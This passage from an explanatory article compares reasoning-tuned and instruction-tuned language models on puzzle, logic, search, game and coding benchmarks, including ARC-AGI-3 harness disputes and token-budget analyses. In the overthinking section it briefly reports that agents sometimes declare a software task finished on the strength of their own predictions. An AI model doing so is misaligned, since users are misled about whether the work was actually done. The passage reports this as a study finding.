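Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking did much better than its Instruct sibling when there were few known terms, but its accuracy was close to chance with 31. The gap opened and then closed again, as in the Apple study, on problems that neither model is likely to have seen. Much stronger models from 2026 failed too, but only on longer problems, and running code made most of the difference disappear:

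| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, no code | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Server errors account for four of the six failures by GPT-5.6 Sol with code at 255 terms.

With 127 known terms and 32 examples, a model without code has over 4,000 small calculations to do, although it can skip those whose switch is off. Koplow and colleagues also tested whether having the right method was enough. They let two smaller Qwen thinking models solve one problem with a program, left the program in the conversation, and gave them the next problem without letting them run code. Accuracy was 0.4% or lower, so the models needed to run code even when they had a working method.

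Most of the measurements in *The Illusion of Thinking* are still sound, except those on river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. Thinking helped both pairs of models with medium-sized puzzles, and long written solutions failed well within the token limit. The claim that these failures show a general limit on reasoning is much weaker, because a model can find a correct method and still make a mistake carrying it out. A gap between thinking and non-thinking models that closes on very long puzzles is therefore poor evidence that the benefits of reasoning training don't transfer.

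### OMEGA's three tests

*OMEGA* tests the effect of problem length separately from other kinds of unfamiliarity. Its 40 problem generators cover arithmetic, algebra, geometry, combinatorics, number theory and logic. For each experiment, Sun, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems with the group-comparison reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek used, then compared its scores before and after. Because the starting model was already instruction-tuned, the change in scores measures what reinforcement learning added to instruction tuning.

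| Test | Example of training | Example of test | Gain on familiar problems | Gain on test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: harder instances | Count the rectangles in an octagon | Count the rectangles in a 12-sided polygon | 38 points on average | 19 points on average |
| Compositional: combined skills | Find common factors of integers; separately, find roots of polynomials | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials | Often large, such as 13% → 69% on rotated polygons | Usually under 6 points |
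| Transformative: a new strategy | Count words by listing cases | Count words by subtracting the forbidden ones | Often large, such as 56 points on matrix rank | Close to zero |

The two averages come from *OMEGA*, Dziri's (2025) blog post about the work. They suggest about half of the gain carried over to harder instances, but this varied by subject. On Zebra puzzles, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the training difficulty and reached 83% on harder puzzles. In geometry, it rose 31 points at the training difficulty and 8 points on harder problems. Adding harder training problems didn't always help. Accuracy on the hardest greatest-common-factor problems, at level 5, stayed at 3% whether the model trained on levels 1–2 or 1–4.

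The results on combined skills are less clear than the summary figure suggests. Sun and colleagues report gains of typically under 6 points in one place, and gains of 7.5 to 15 points on the original pairs of skills in another. When they replaced one or both skills in a pair, the gains mostly shrank or vanished. So some transfer occurred, but it depended on how closely the skills were related.

One of the word-counting problems illustrates what is meant by a new strategy. In the training problems, a model counts the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do by taking each possible number of c's in turn. In the test problem, it counts the $n$-letter words when a, b and c are each available $n-1$ times. Working through the cases takes longer as $n$ grows, but the model can instead start with all $3^n$ words and subtract the three that repeat one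 letter throughout, since the limit excludes only those. The answer is $3^n - 3$.

Training almost never led the model to a shortcut like this. Its score rose by 10 points in one category, but only because the familiar method still worked on the simpler test problems. On matrix rank, its test score fell by 30 points from 70%. This fits Cheng and colleagues' account that training on one strategy makes a model less likely to use another.

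This evidence comes from a small model and a short training run. In most of the transformative categories, the starting score was below 20%, so it also had little room to fall, and there was no sign that the model could use the new strategy at all. Koplow and colleagues take reported solutions to previously unsolved problems as a sign that reasoning models can go somewhat beyond their training data. Their example is a manuscript on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, that OpenAI released in September 2026. Such results include no comparison with an instruction-tuned model, so we can't tell from them how much the reasoning training contributed.

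### Proofs longer than those in training

Writing out steps can make a model worse, even on logic, where it seems an obvious advantage. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) generated more than 23 million logical statements with computer-checkable proofs. They fine-tuned two versions of each starting model, one to write a proof before saying whether the statement was true or false, and one to give only the verdict. They trained both versions on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median, then tested them on statements that needed longer proofs.

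The researchers describe each set of statements by its breadth, which is the number of different statements of a given size, and its depth, which is the number of steps a proof takes. A boule, a round loaf, stands for a broad and shallow set, and a baguette stands for a narrow and deep one.

| Set of statements | Breadth | Depth | More accurate on longer proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any statement in propositional logic | Greatest | Lower | Usually the version that writes proofs |
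| Statements using only "if … then" | Great | Lower | Usually the version that writes proofs |
| Statements with only "or" in the conclusion | Least | Higher | The direct version |
| Whether a set of pigeons can fit into too few holes | Small | Greatest | The direct version, by up to 50 points |

The same pattern appeared in models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The 50-point difference came from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the largest that the researchers had the resources to train on the pigeonhole problems.

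The Kempner Institute's blog post on the work, *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), suggests that long reasoning dilutes the information a model needs for the answer. The breakdown of errors points more specifically to a failure to finish. On deep problems, the versions that wrote proofs often never reached a verdict, though they generally made fewer wrong true-or-false judgements. For the "or" statements, a proof may also take more steps than necessary, since a model only has to check whether one statement appears in a list.

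The comparison is well controlled because the two versions differ only in whether they learned from proofs. But the proofs followed a fixed search procedure, including its dead ends, and the models learned to imitate it. A model trained by RLVR could find a shorter method, so the 50-point loss may not apply to commercial reasoning models. Still, the result shows that learning to write out steps can hurt performance when new problems need many more steps than the training problems did.

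### Chains of implications and contradictions

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) compared seven instruction-tuned and nine reasoning-tuned open models on an even simpler kind of logic. The prompt contained a chain of rules about made-up words, such as "if A then B" and "if B then C", and stated that the first item was true. The model had to say whether the last item was true, false or indeterminate. With 128 links, all seven instruction-tuned models scored 100% over 20 trials, while the reasoning-tuned models ranged from 70% to 100%.

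In another test, the researchers used a five-link chain and added a statement that contradicted the second step. They counted only the answer "indeterminate" as correct. The instruction-tuned models scored 0% to 0.3%, and the reasoning-tuned models scored 7.5% to 72.5%.

The perfect scores on long chains don't show that the instruction-tuned models followed 128 steps, because the correct answer to every one of those questions was "true". A model that always answered "true" would score 100% on the chains and 0% on the contradictions, and the instruction-tuned models scored almost exactly that. A few of them made mistakes when the researchers added irrelevant rules, so not all of them answered "true" every time.

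The contradiction test better separates reasoning-tuned from instruction-tuned models, because spotting the conflict requires following the chain for two steps. Its scoring is disputable, though, because the prompt included no instruction to answer "indeterminate" when the rules conflicted. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so "true" is a defensible answer.

Most of the models also come from different families. The gap differs greatly between two roughly matched pairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never gave the expected answer, while DeepSeek's distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama gave it in 29 of 40 trials. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the instruction-tuned version scored 0 out of 40 and the reasoning version scored 3.

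### New visual rules

Each ARC-AGI puzzle has its own rule for changing a grid of colours, so the puzzles test something other than the ability to work through more steps. The table shows some of the scores that ARC Prize published in mid-2025 for reasoning-tuned and instruction-tuned models on the semi-private tasks.

| Model | Kind | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Instruction-tuned | 4.4% | 0.0% |
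| Grok 3 | Instruction-tuned | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Grok 3 Mini, low effort | Reasoning-tuned | 16.5% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | Reasoning-tuned | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4, 16,000 thinking tokens | Thinking on | 35.7% | 8.6% |
| o3, high effort | Reasoning-tuned | 60.8% | 6.5% |

On ARC-AGI-1, every reasoning model in the table scored at least 10 points higher than the instruction-tuned ones. None of these comparisons is a matched pair, but one of them rules out greater size or spending as the reason for the gap. Grok 3 Mini, a reasoning model, scored three times as high as the instruction-tuned Grok 3, although it is smaller and cost about the same to run, roughly one cent per task. Differences in training data could still explain its lead.

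ARC-AGI-2 was too hard for the models at the time to show much of a gap. The best score, 8.6%, corresponds to about ten of the 120 tasks, and the difference between Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini corresponds to less than one task.

The published effort settings are only a limited guide to how much extra reasoning helps. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3.8% on ARC-AGI-2 at its default setting, at 81 cents per task, and 3.4% with a thinking budget of 1,000 tokens, at 80 cents. The similar costs show that the budget barely changed how much the model wrote, and ARC Prize noted that Gemini models follow such budgets very loosely. Spending had a clearer effect at the top of the ARC-AGI-1 table, where an early version of o3 scored 75.7% at about $200 per task, compared with 50 cents per task for the released model at high effort.

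By November 2026, leading models had nearly reached the maximum score on both sets. Reasoning models can evidently learn to solve this kind of puzzle, but by then the format was familiar and developers could have trained on many similar tasks. The lower scores from 2025 are therefore better evidence of how models handle new rules, and in those results reasoning models clearly did better on ARC-AGI-1.

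## Do reasoning models do better when they must act and learn from feedback?

Large reasoning models usually do better than instruction-tuned ones on tasks that require gathering information along the way, but some small reasoning models do worse. Few of these comparisons use matched pairs of models. The harness, the software that controls a model's input and memory, can affect the result more than the reasoning setting does.

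A written question usually contains everything a model needs to answer it. In an interactive task, the model also has to choose what to find out, remember the results and revise its plan when they don't fit. Revising a plan seems especially hard. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built 474 games in which a model questions a hidden system and then submits an answer. In one variation, the system answered the model's second question wrongly and corrected the mistake on the next turn. This lowered success rates much more than adding irrelevant text did.

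### Searching for the facts

*GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) turns the school word problems of GSM8K into search tasks. The researchers separated each question from its facts, wrote each fact into a longer document and put all the documents into one database. The model saw only the question. Each search returned five documents, and the model could ask for more.

| Model | Kind | Searches per problem | Found every document | Correct |
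|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Reasoning-tuned | 13.3 | 53% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning-tuned | 10.0 | 52% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning-tuned | 2.9 | 25% | 38% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 5.4 | 24% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | Instruction-tuned | 1.9 | 22% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Instruction-tuned | 0.9 | 8% | 19% |

When Zhu and colleagues supplied the documents, GPT-5 scored about 33 points higher than when it had to search for them, and DeepSeek-V3 scored about 80 points higher. Both then solved nearly every problem, so the 47-point gap between them appeared only when they had to search. Their similar scores with the documents don't show that they reason equally well, because the researchers had kept only problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve with the documents, which left little room for the scores to differ.

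DeepSeek-V3 averaged less than one search per problem, so it often answered without looking anything up. Kimi-K2-Instruct searched more than Gemini 2.5 Pro and matched its accuracy. Models that returned to topics they had searched earlier also did better, and giving models a tool that encouraged this helped more than forcing them to continue for more rounds.

### Discovering a hidden rule

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) adapts a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was only that the numbers increase, but people tended to assume something narrower, such as even numbers rising by two, and to propose only examples that fitted their assumption.

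FALSIFYBENCH uses words instead of numbers. In one game, the player sees "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", and the hidden rule is that all three are animals. On each turn, the player can propose three more items and learn whether all of them fit the rule, or it can guess the rule. The player has 20 turns, and the only penalty for a wrong guess is losing that turn.

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested 12 models on 100 games. The best instruction-tuned model, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%, and the other instruction-tuned models won 33–35%. The best reasoning models, GPT-5.2-Chat and GPT-OSS-120B, won 75% and 68%. But two small reasoning models, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-Nano, won only 21% and 12%, fewer than any instruction-tuned model.

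The stronger reasoning models were more willing to test items that they expected not to fit the rule. Suppose the player thinks the rule is "vertebrates" when it is really "animals". Proposing a trout, a robin and a horse is a positive test, because all three fit the player's hypothesis. They also fit the real rule, so the answer can't reveal the mistake. Proposing an ant, a crab and a snail is a negative test, because none is a vertebrate. If the player learns that these fit too, it can tell that its hypothesis is too narrow. Proposing a chair, a hammer and a lamp is also a negative test, but the answer can't help the player choose between the two rules because these items fit neither.

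Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests and 24% of GPT-OSS-20B's, compared with 66–82% for the instruction-tuned models. Across the 12 models, those that made positive tests more often tended to win fewer games (rank correlation −0.78). Individual models also made positive tests more often in the games they lost. For GPT-5.2-Chat, the share was 50% in games it lost and 20% in games it won.

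Bertolazzi and colleagues call negative testing the main driver of success. Their evidence is correlational, and the difficulty of a game could explain part of it. When the rule was "artifact", a category that includes churches, guitars and missiles, models won least often and relied most on positive tests. GPT-5-Nano's results also complicate the claim. It disproved its own hypothesis in 27% of tests, compared with only 18% for Llama-4-Maverick, yet Llama won almost three times as many games. Llama made nearly seven guesses per game, and since wrong guesses carried little penalty, it could use them to try broader and broader categories.

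The comparison between the two kinds of model is also only loosely controlled. The instruction-tuned models came from DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral, while the strongest reasoning models came from OpenAI, so they differ in size, age and training data. All the players also had to give a hypothesis and explain each choice. The explanation came after the proposed items, so it couldn't improve that choice, but it stayed in the conversation and could inform the next one. Finally, the 100 games had only five different answers (animal, artifact, body part, food and plant), so they provide less information than 100 unrelated games would.

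### Games with and without the rules

A model can lose a game because it never discovered the rules or because it couldn't use them. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by telling a model the rules. Its 70 text games have hidden rules and goals, and most show only a short line of characters. Many also have a sandbox for experiments. In one game, the player uses an object to build a bridge, then finds a barrier that is too wide for it. In the sandbox, the player can discover that standing on a particular symbol triples the bridge's length.

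Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games without the rules and 69 with them. The rules explained how each game worked and how to win it, but left out strategies and move sequences. Gemini hardly used the sandbox when it had them. Its main difficulty was therefore discovering the rules, since it could plan and carry out a solution in nearly every game once it knew them.

This failure differs from the one on long Tower of Hanoi puzzles, where models knew the rules but made mistakes carrying out the moves. An interactive benchmark that reports only wins and losses can't distinguish the two. On DiG-bench, the strongest model, Claude Opus 5, won 50 games, and the weakest, Qwen3.6-27B, won one. Battleday and colleagues didn't rerun any model with reasoning off, so these results don't show how much reasoning training helps with discovery.

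### How a harness can erase a model's memory

ARC-AGI-3 also hides its rules and goals, but its games take place on a coloured grid. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed it.

In May 2026, two leading reasoning models could barely play the games in ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In 160 replays, the models often identified an action's effect but not its purpose. They also misidentified games as familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout. Opus completed the first level of one game in 37 actions, even though it misinterpreted a click as teleporting its character. The next level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered from the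 mistake.

ARC Prize attributed these failures to the models, but the harness may have caused some of them. GPT-5.5 recognised that one game worked like a mirror, but then kept returning to other theories. A model would be more likely to return to theories it had rejected if it couldn't remember why it rejected them.

OpenAI found that the official harness did erase part of its models' memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems:

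- After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh on every turn.
- Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages, so the model also lost its early observations and actions.

OpenAI changed both settings. "Retained reasoning" keeps the private reasoning in the conversation, and "compaction" replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off its beginning. With both turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. It spent less time thinking before each action because it no longer had to start its reasoning over.

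OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the mechanism is plausible. If a harness keeps visible text and deletes private reasoning, it deletes most of a reasoning model's working but little of an instruction-tuned model's, so the measured gap between the two will be smaller than if both kept their working.

### GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) is the most detailed comparison of reasoning settings in an interactive test. It reports scores for one model at six effort levels in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

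| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain from the adapter (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | +61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | +80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | +59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | +45.1 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | +39.1 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | +35.9 |

The gap between Astra's scores at maximum reasoning effort and at none is 27.5 points in the Standard harness and 1.9 points with the adapter. Switching the harness made a bigger difference than changing the effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter at "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

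The gap nearly disappears partly because of a ceiling effect, as these games had become too easy for Astra to show how much reasoning helped. If we treat the scores as chances of success, maximum effort multiplies the odds by 3.1 in the Standard harness and by 2.4 with the adapter, so the benefit shrinks much less in odds than in points. This comparison is rough because the scores measure efficiency rather than the share of games won. With the adapter, "high" also beat "max" by 1.3 points, so a 1.9-point gap may be mostly noise.

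The Standard harness leaves more room for a gap, but the size of the measured gap depends on the baseline setting. Astra scored 17.7 points lower at "low" than at "none", so a researcher who used "low" as the non-reasoning setting would report a gap of 45.2 points instead of 27.5. This matters in practice because some of the strongest models have no "none" setting.

### What "none" still allows

At the "none" setting, Astra could still write out some of its reasoning in its visible reply before choosing a move, much as Qwen3-8B did with thinking off. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking agent*, the guide to the testing software, explains that a model may reply with free text as long as it names an available action. Astra could also carry notes from one turn to the next. One published note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for changing the lengths of two mechanisms in order.

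This might explain why "none" beat "low" in the Standard harness. Astra's reasoning at "low" may have been hidden and lost after each move, while at "none" it may have put more of its reasoning into visible notes, which the harness kept. Counting the visible tokens at each setting would test this.

In the Standard harness, the run at "none" cost about $50,000, almost twice as much as the run at maximum effort. Astra may have written long visible replies or needed more moves, each of which requires another request to the model, but the cost alone doesn't show which.

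The adapter raised the score at the "none" setting by 61.5 points. Retained reasoning can't account for much of that if there was little private reasoning to retain. Compaction is a more likely cause, but it makes the meaning of "none" even less clear. To summarise a long game, a model has to decide which observations matter and what they imply, so writing the summary may itself involve some reasoning.

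### The case for a common harness

ARC Prize defends its Standard harness on the grounds that it gives every developer's models the same interface and supplies all the information needed to solve each game. ARC Prize argues that a future artificial general intelligence should succeed under those conditions by choosing for itself what to write down. The Provider Adapter instead measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it.

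But a common interface matches how some models were trained more closely than others. OpenAI trains and sells its models with their private reasoning retained, so removing it tests them under unusual conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a related dispute over whether ARC Prize used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features already available for Claude.

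François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, accepted general settings that any customer can use but ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that different settings create "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs clearly. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

Many press comparisons ignored these differences. The Decoder compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the first score came from the public games and the second from the leaderboard. Even in the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard's semi-private ones. TNW admits that it compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a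 very large improvement.

More elaborate harnesses add tools as well as memory. One called PRO-LONG let Astra run code. For a maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrol movements. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human baseline had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

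Tools don't always help. Battleday and colleagues ran Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the hardest DiG-bench games with a basic harness and with a full agent harness, and neither model did better with the full one. The basic harness already retained each model's reasoning, and most games were short enough for the model to see the whole history. This suggests memory may account for much of the benefit of a better harness, but most results came from single runs and the two benchmarks use very different games.

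### High scores on puzzles, low scores on games

By November 2026, the leading models had nearly reached the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3, while others that did well on the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles still scored close to zero. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a score may come from either harness, and the results table doesn't show which. Other published figures identify the harness only for OpenAI's older models.

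| Model | Tested | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-3 | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 100.0% | Not stated |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 99.1% | Not stated |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 97.7% | Not stated |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 99.95% | Provider Adapter, judging by the score |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5% | 72.4% | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 7.8% | Standard |
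| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 94.5% | 5.8% | Not stated |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 89.0% | 2.8% | Not stated |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 2.6% | Not stated |

The harness could explain part of the difference between the top and bottom of this table, but probably not all of it. The adapter's largest proportional improvement in the Astra experiment was 5.6-fold, at low effort. The same increase would take DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 5.8% to about 33%, still far below the leaders. But harness effects may not be proportional, so confirming this would require testing the same model in both harnesses.

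Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have the same score on ARC-AGI-1 but differ by about 70 points on ARC-AGI-3. A high score on puzzles that show all the evidence at once is therefore a poor predictor of performance on games that require exploration. Some of the models may have trained on the older puzzles. The table has no matched instruction-tuned models, so we can't tell from it whether reasoning training helped the low scorers at all.

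Practice on similar games may also have raised scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 made a large gain on ARC-AGI-3 but improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. On a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this fits training on similar games. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

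ARC-AGI-3 may also be hard for reasons other than discovery. Battleday and colleagues translated five of its games into text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people took. They argue that the original games are hard partly because models must read the grid. But their harness also retained Gemini's reasoning, so the change of format may not fully explain the result.

### Thinking instead of acting

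A model that can reason at length may try to predict the result of an action instead of taking it. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied this in 4,018 recorded attempts by 19 models to fix real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. They identified three patterns:

- In analysis paralysis, the model keeps planning and makes little progress.
- In rogue actions, it issues several dependent actions at once without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
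- In premature disengagement, it gives up or declares the task finished on the strength of its own predictions.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each record from 0 to 10 for overthinking, without being told whether the fix had worked. Its scores agreed well with those of four human experts on a sample of 20 records. On average, reasoning models had overthinking scores nearly three times as high as other models. Within both groups, higher overthinking scores were associated with fewer solved problems.

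This doesn't show that more reasoning made the models worse. OpenAI's o1 solved 29.1% of the problems at high effort and 21.0% at low effort, so the extra reasoning helped, though it raised the cost from $400 to $1,400. The overthinking score also counts behaviors other than long reasoning, such as giving up early and issuing several actions at once. Giving up early lowers the success rate whatever the cause, and a model may issue several actions at once because it hasn't learned the harness's format. Cuadron and colleagues suggest that training models to call tools directly could reduce the problem.

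The overthinking score was still useful for choosing between attempts. When the researchers ran o1 twice at low effort and kept the attempt with the lower score, it solved 27.3% of the problems for $800. Choosing between the two at random would have given a success rate of about 21%. With three attempts, the rate rose to 30.3%, slightly above the high-effort result and at a lower cost.

### When an agent needs to think

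Reasoning before every action may be unnecessary, because a plan made on one turn can guide several later ones. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*When Should Agents Think?*, 2026) tested this on Qwen3.5-9B's successful attempts at science experiments and online shopping. They kept the reasoning up to a certain turn, deleted the rest and checked whether the model would still choose the same actions. Some reasoning helped only with the next action, but some supported several more.

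They then developed a training method that removes reasoning the model doesn't need. Let $\ell(a_j)$ be the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of action $a_j$. For each turn $t$ after the first, the method deletes the reasoning and measures how much less likely the current and later actions become:

$$d_j = \ell(a_j \mid \text{reasoning kept}) - \ell(a_j \mid \text{reasoning deleted}), \qquad j \geq t$$

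If every $d_j$ is below a small threshold, the reasoning is left out. A $d_j$ of 0.1 means the probability of a typical token in the action fell by about 10%. The model trains on the shortened examples and then with reinforcement learning, which teaches it to skip reasoning on similar turns.

This training method used 32% to 80% fewer reasoning tokens on four benchmarks than ordinary fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, with similar success rates. The largest saving was on WebShop, the shopping benchmark, where the trained model solved 53.4% of tasks using an average of 535 reasoning tokens per task. The original Qwen3.5-9B solved 15.6% using an average of 2,713. Most of that improvement in success presumably came from practice on the tasks, but the result shows that an agent can reason much less and still do far better. Tests in which a model thinks either before every action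 or not at all leave out this middle option.

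## How much of the gap comes from training, and how much from longer answers?

Training and longer answers both contribute to the gap, and their shares depend on the token budget. Reasoning-tuned models often beat instruction-tuned ones even when researchers make them skip their long reasoning. On hard problems, longer reasoning raises their scores further, up to a point.

If each model can give a long or a short answer, the raw gap splits into two parts:

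$$S_R^{\text{long}} - S_I^{\text{short}} = \left(S_R^{\text{long}} - S_R^{\text{short}}\right) + \left(S_R^{\text{short}} - S_I^{\text{short}}\right)$$

Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B scored 63% on the 2024 AIME with thinking on and 24% with it off, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 7%. Longer answers account for 39 of the 56 points between the highest and lowest scores, but that gain also depends on training, because an instruction-tuned model wouldn't necessarily make good use of 11,000 tokens. The other 17 points reflect better pretraining as well as reasoning training.

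Researchers try to separate the effect of training from that of longer answers by giving reasoning-tuned and instruction-tuned models equal token budgets, comparing one long answer with many short ones, or making a reasoning model answer without writing out its reasoning.

### One model at several lengths

*Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a one-trillion-parameter model that its developers trained by reinforcement learning to answer at three lengths, depending on an instruction in the prompt. On two American mathematics contests from 2026, it scored:

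| Mode | Average tokens, all tests | AIME | HMMT, February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% |

Going from low to medium added about 22 points on each contest. Going from medium to high added 0.6 points on one contest and 4.3 on the other, and used another 12,700 tokens per answer.

Effort settings are a poor substitute for counting tokens. *PetriBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about systems that change state, reports that model families often used very different numbers of tokens at similar effort labels. In *ReasonLab* (2026), models at medium effort used only 7% to 20% of their reasoning budget. Raising the budget is unlikely to change a model's answers if the model doesn't come close to using it all.

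### One long answer or ten short ones

Suppose a reasoning model writes one 10,000-token answer. For the same number of tokens, it or another model could write ten 1,000-token answers. If each short answer has a 20% chance of being right and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one is right is

$$\text{pass@10} = 1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

Reaching that 89% in practice requires a way to identify the correct answer among the ten, such as a proof checker or a thorough set of software tests. Picking an answer at random instead brings the success rate back to 20%.

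A majority vote needs no checker, but its accuracy depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If they are all different, the correct answer wins whenever it appears at least twice, and the vote is right about 65% of the time. If 40% of attempts make the same mistake and the other wrong answers all differ, the vote is right only about 20% of the time, no better than a single answer. More attempts then make the vote less accurate, and with 100 answers it would almost always pick the mistake.

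The 89% figure also holds only if the model has a 20% chance of solving this particular problem on each attempt. A model that always solves the same fifth of the problems and never solves the others also has an average accuracy of 20%, but its pass@10 is still 20%.

Picking the best of several runs was difficult on *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information. Running GPT-5.6 Terra three times and taking a majority vote tripled the tokens used but changed the score by only 0.5 points. Using the reference answer to pick the best run for each task added 4.5 points, but a real user wouldn't have that answer.

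### Making a reasoning model skip its working

*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on seven benchmarks. To suppress the model's thinking, the researchers filled in its thinking section with "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model then went straight to its solution, which could still include steps.

On two theorem-proving benchmarks, the model did about as well without thinking as with it, using less than a third of the tokens. On the other benchmarks, it did worse without thinking on the first try but caught up when it had many attempts. Even without thinking, it clearly beat Qwen-32B-Instruct on theorem proving, the AIME and LiveCodeBench. This suggests that training on long reasoning had improved its short solutions too, although the two models' post-training differed in other ways.

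Ma and colleagues then set equal token limits and made the model give a final answer when it reached them. With 700 tokens on the 2023 AMC, a school mathematics contest, it scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it. At around 3,500 tokens, the model did better with thinking when it had one attempt, but better without it when it had two or more. The 700-token result mostly shows that long reasoning works poorly under a very small limit, since a model that normally writes thousands of tokens has barely started by then.

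The advantage of skipping also shrank when the researchers had to choose one answer without a checker:

| Test, tokens per answer | Thinking | At least one correct | Majority vote | Vote weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 AIME, 3,500 | On | 73.3% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| | Skipped | 77.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| 2025 AIME, 3,500 | On | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| | Skipped | 53.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
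| 2023 AMC, 2,400 | On | 92.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| | Skipped | 95.0% | 77.5% | 85.0% |

On the 2025 AIME, a lead of almost 14 points shrank to one problem out of 30. Ma and colleagues also report slightly higher accuracy on a set of olympiad problems with a ninth of the latency. But they measured latency by the longest of several answers written in parallel, so this doesn't mean the model used a ninth of the tokens.

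*AdaptThink* (2025) reports that thinking helped notably only on challenging problems, and describes a training method that teaches a model when to skip it.

### The dispute over pass@k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether RLVR adds abilities by giving models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are correct, the estimate of pass@k for that problem is

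$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

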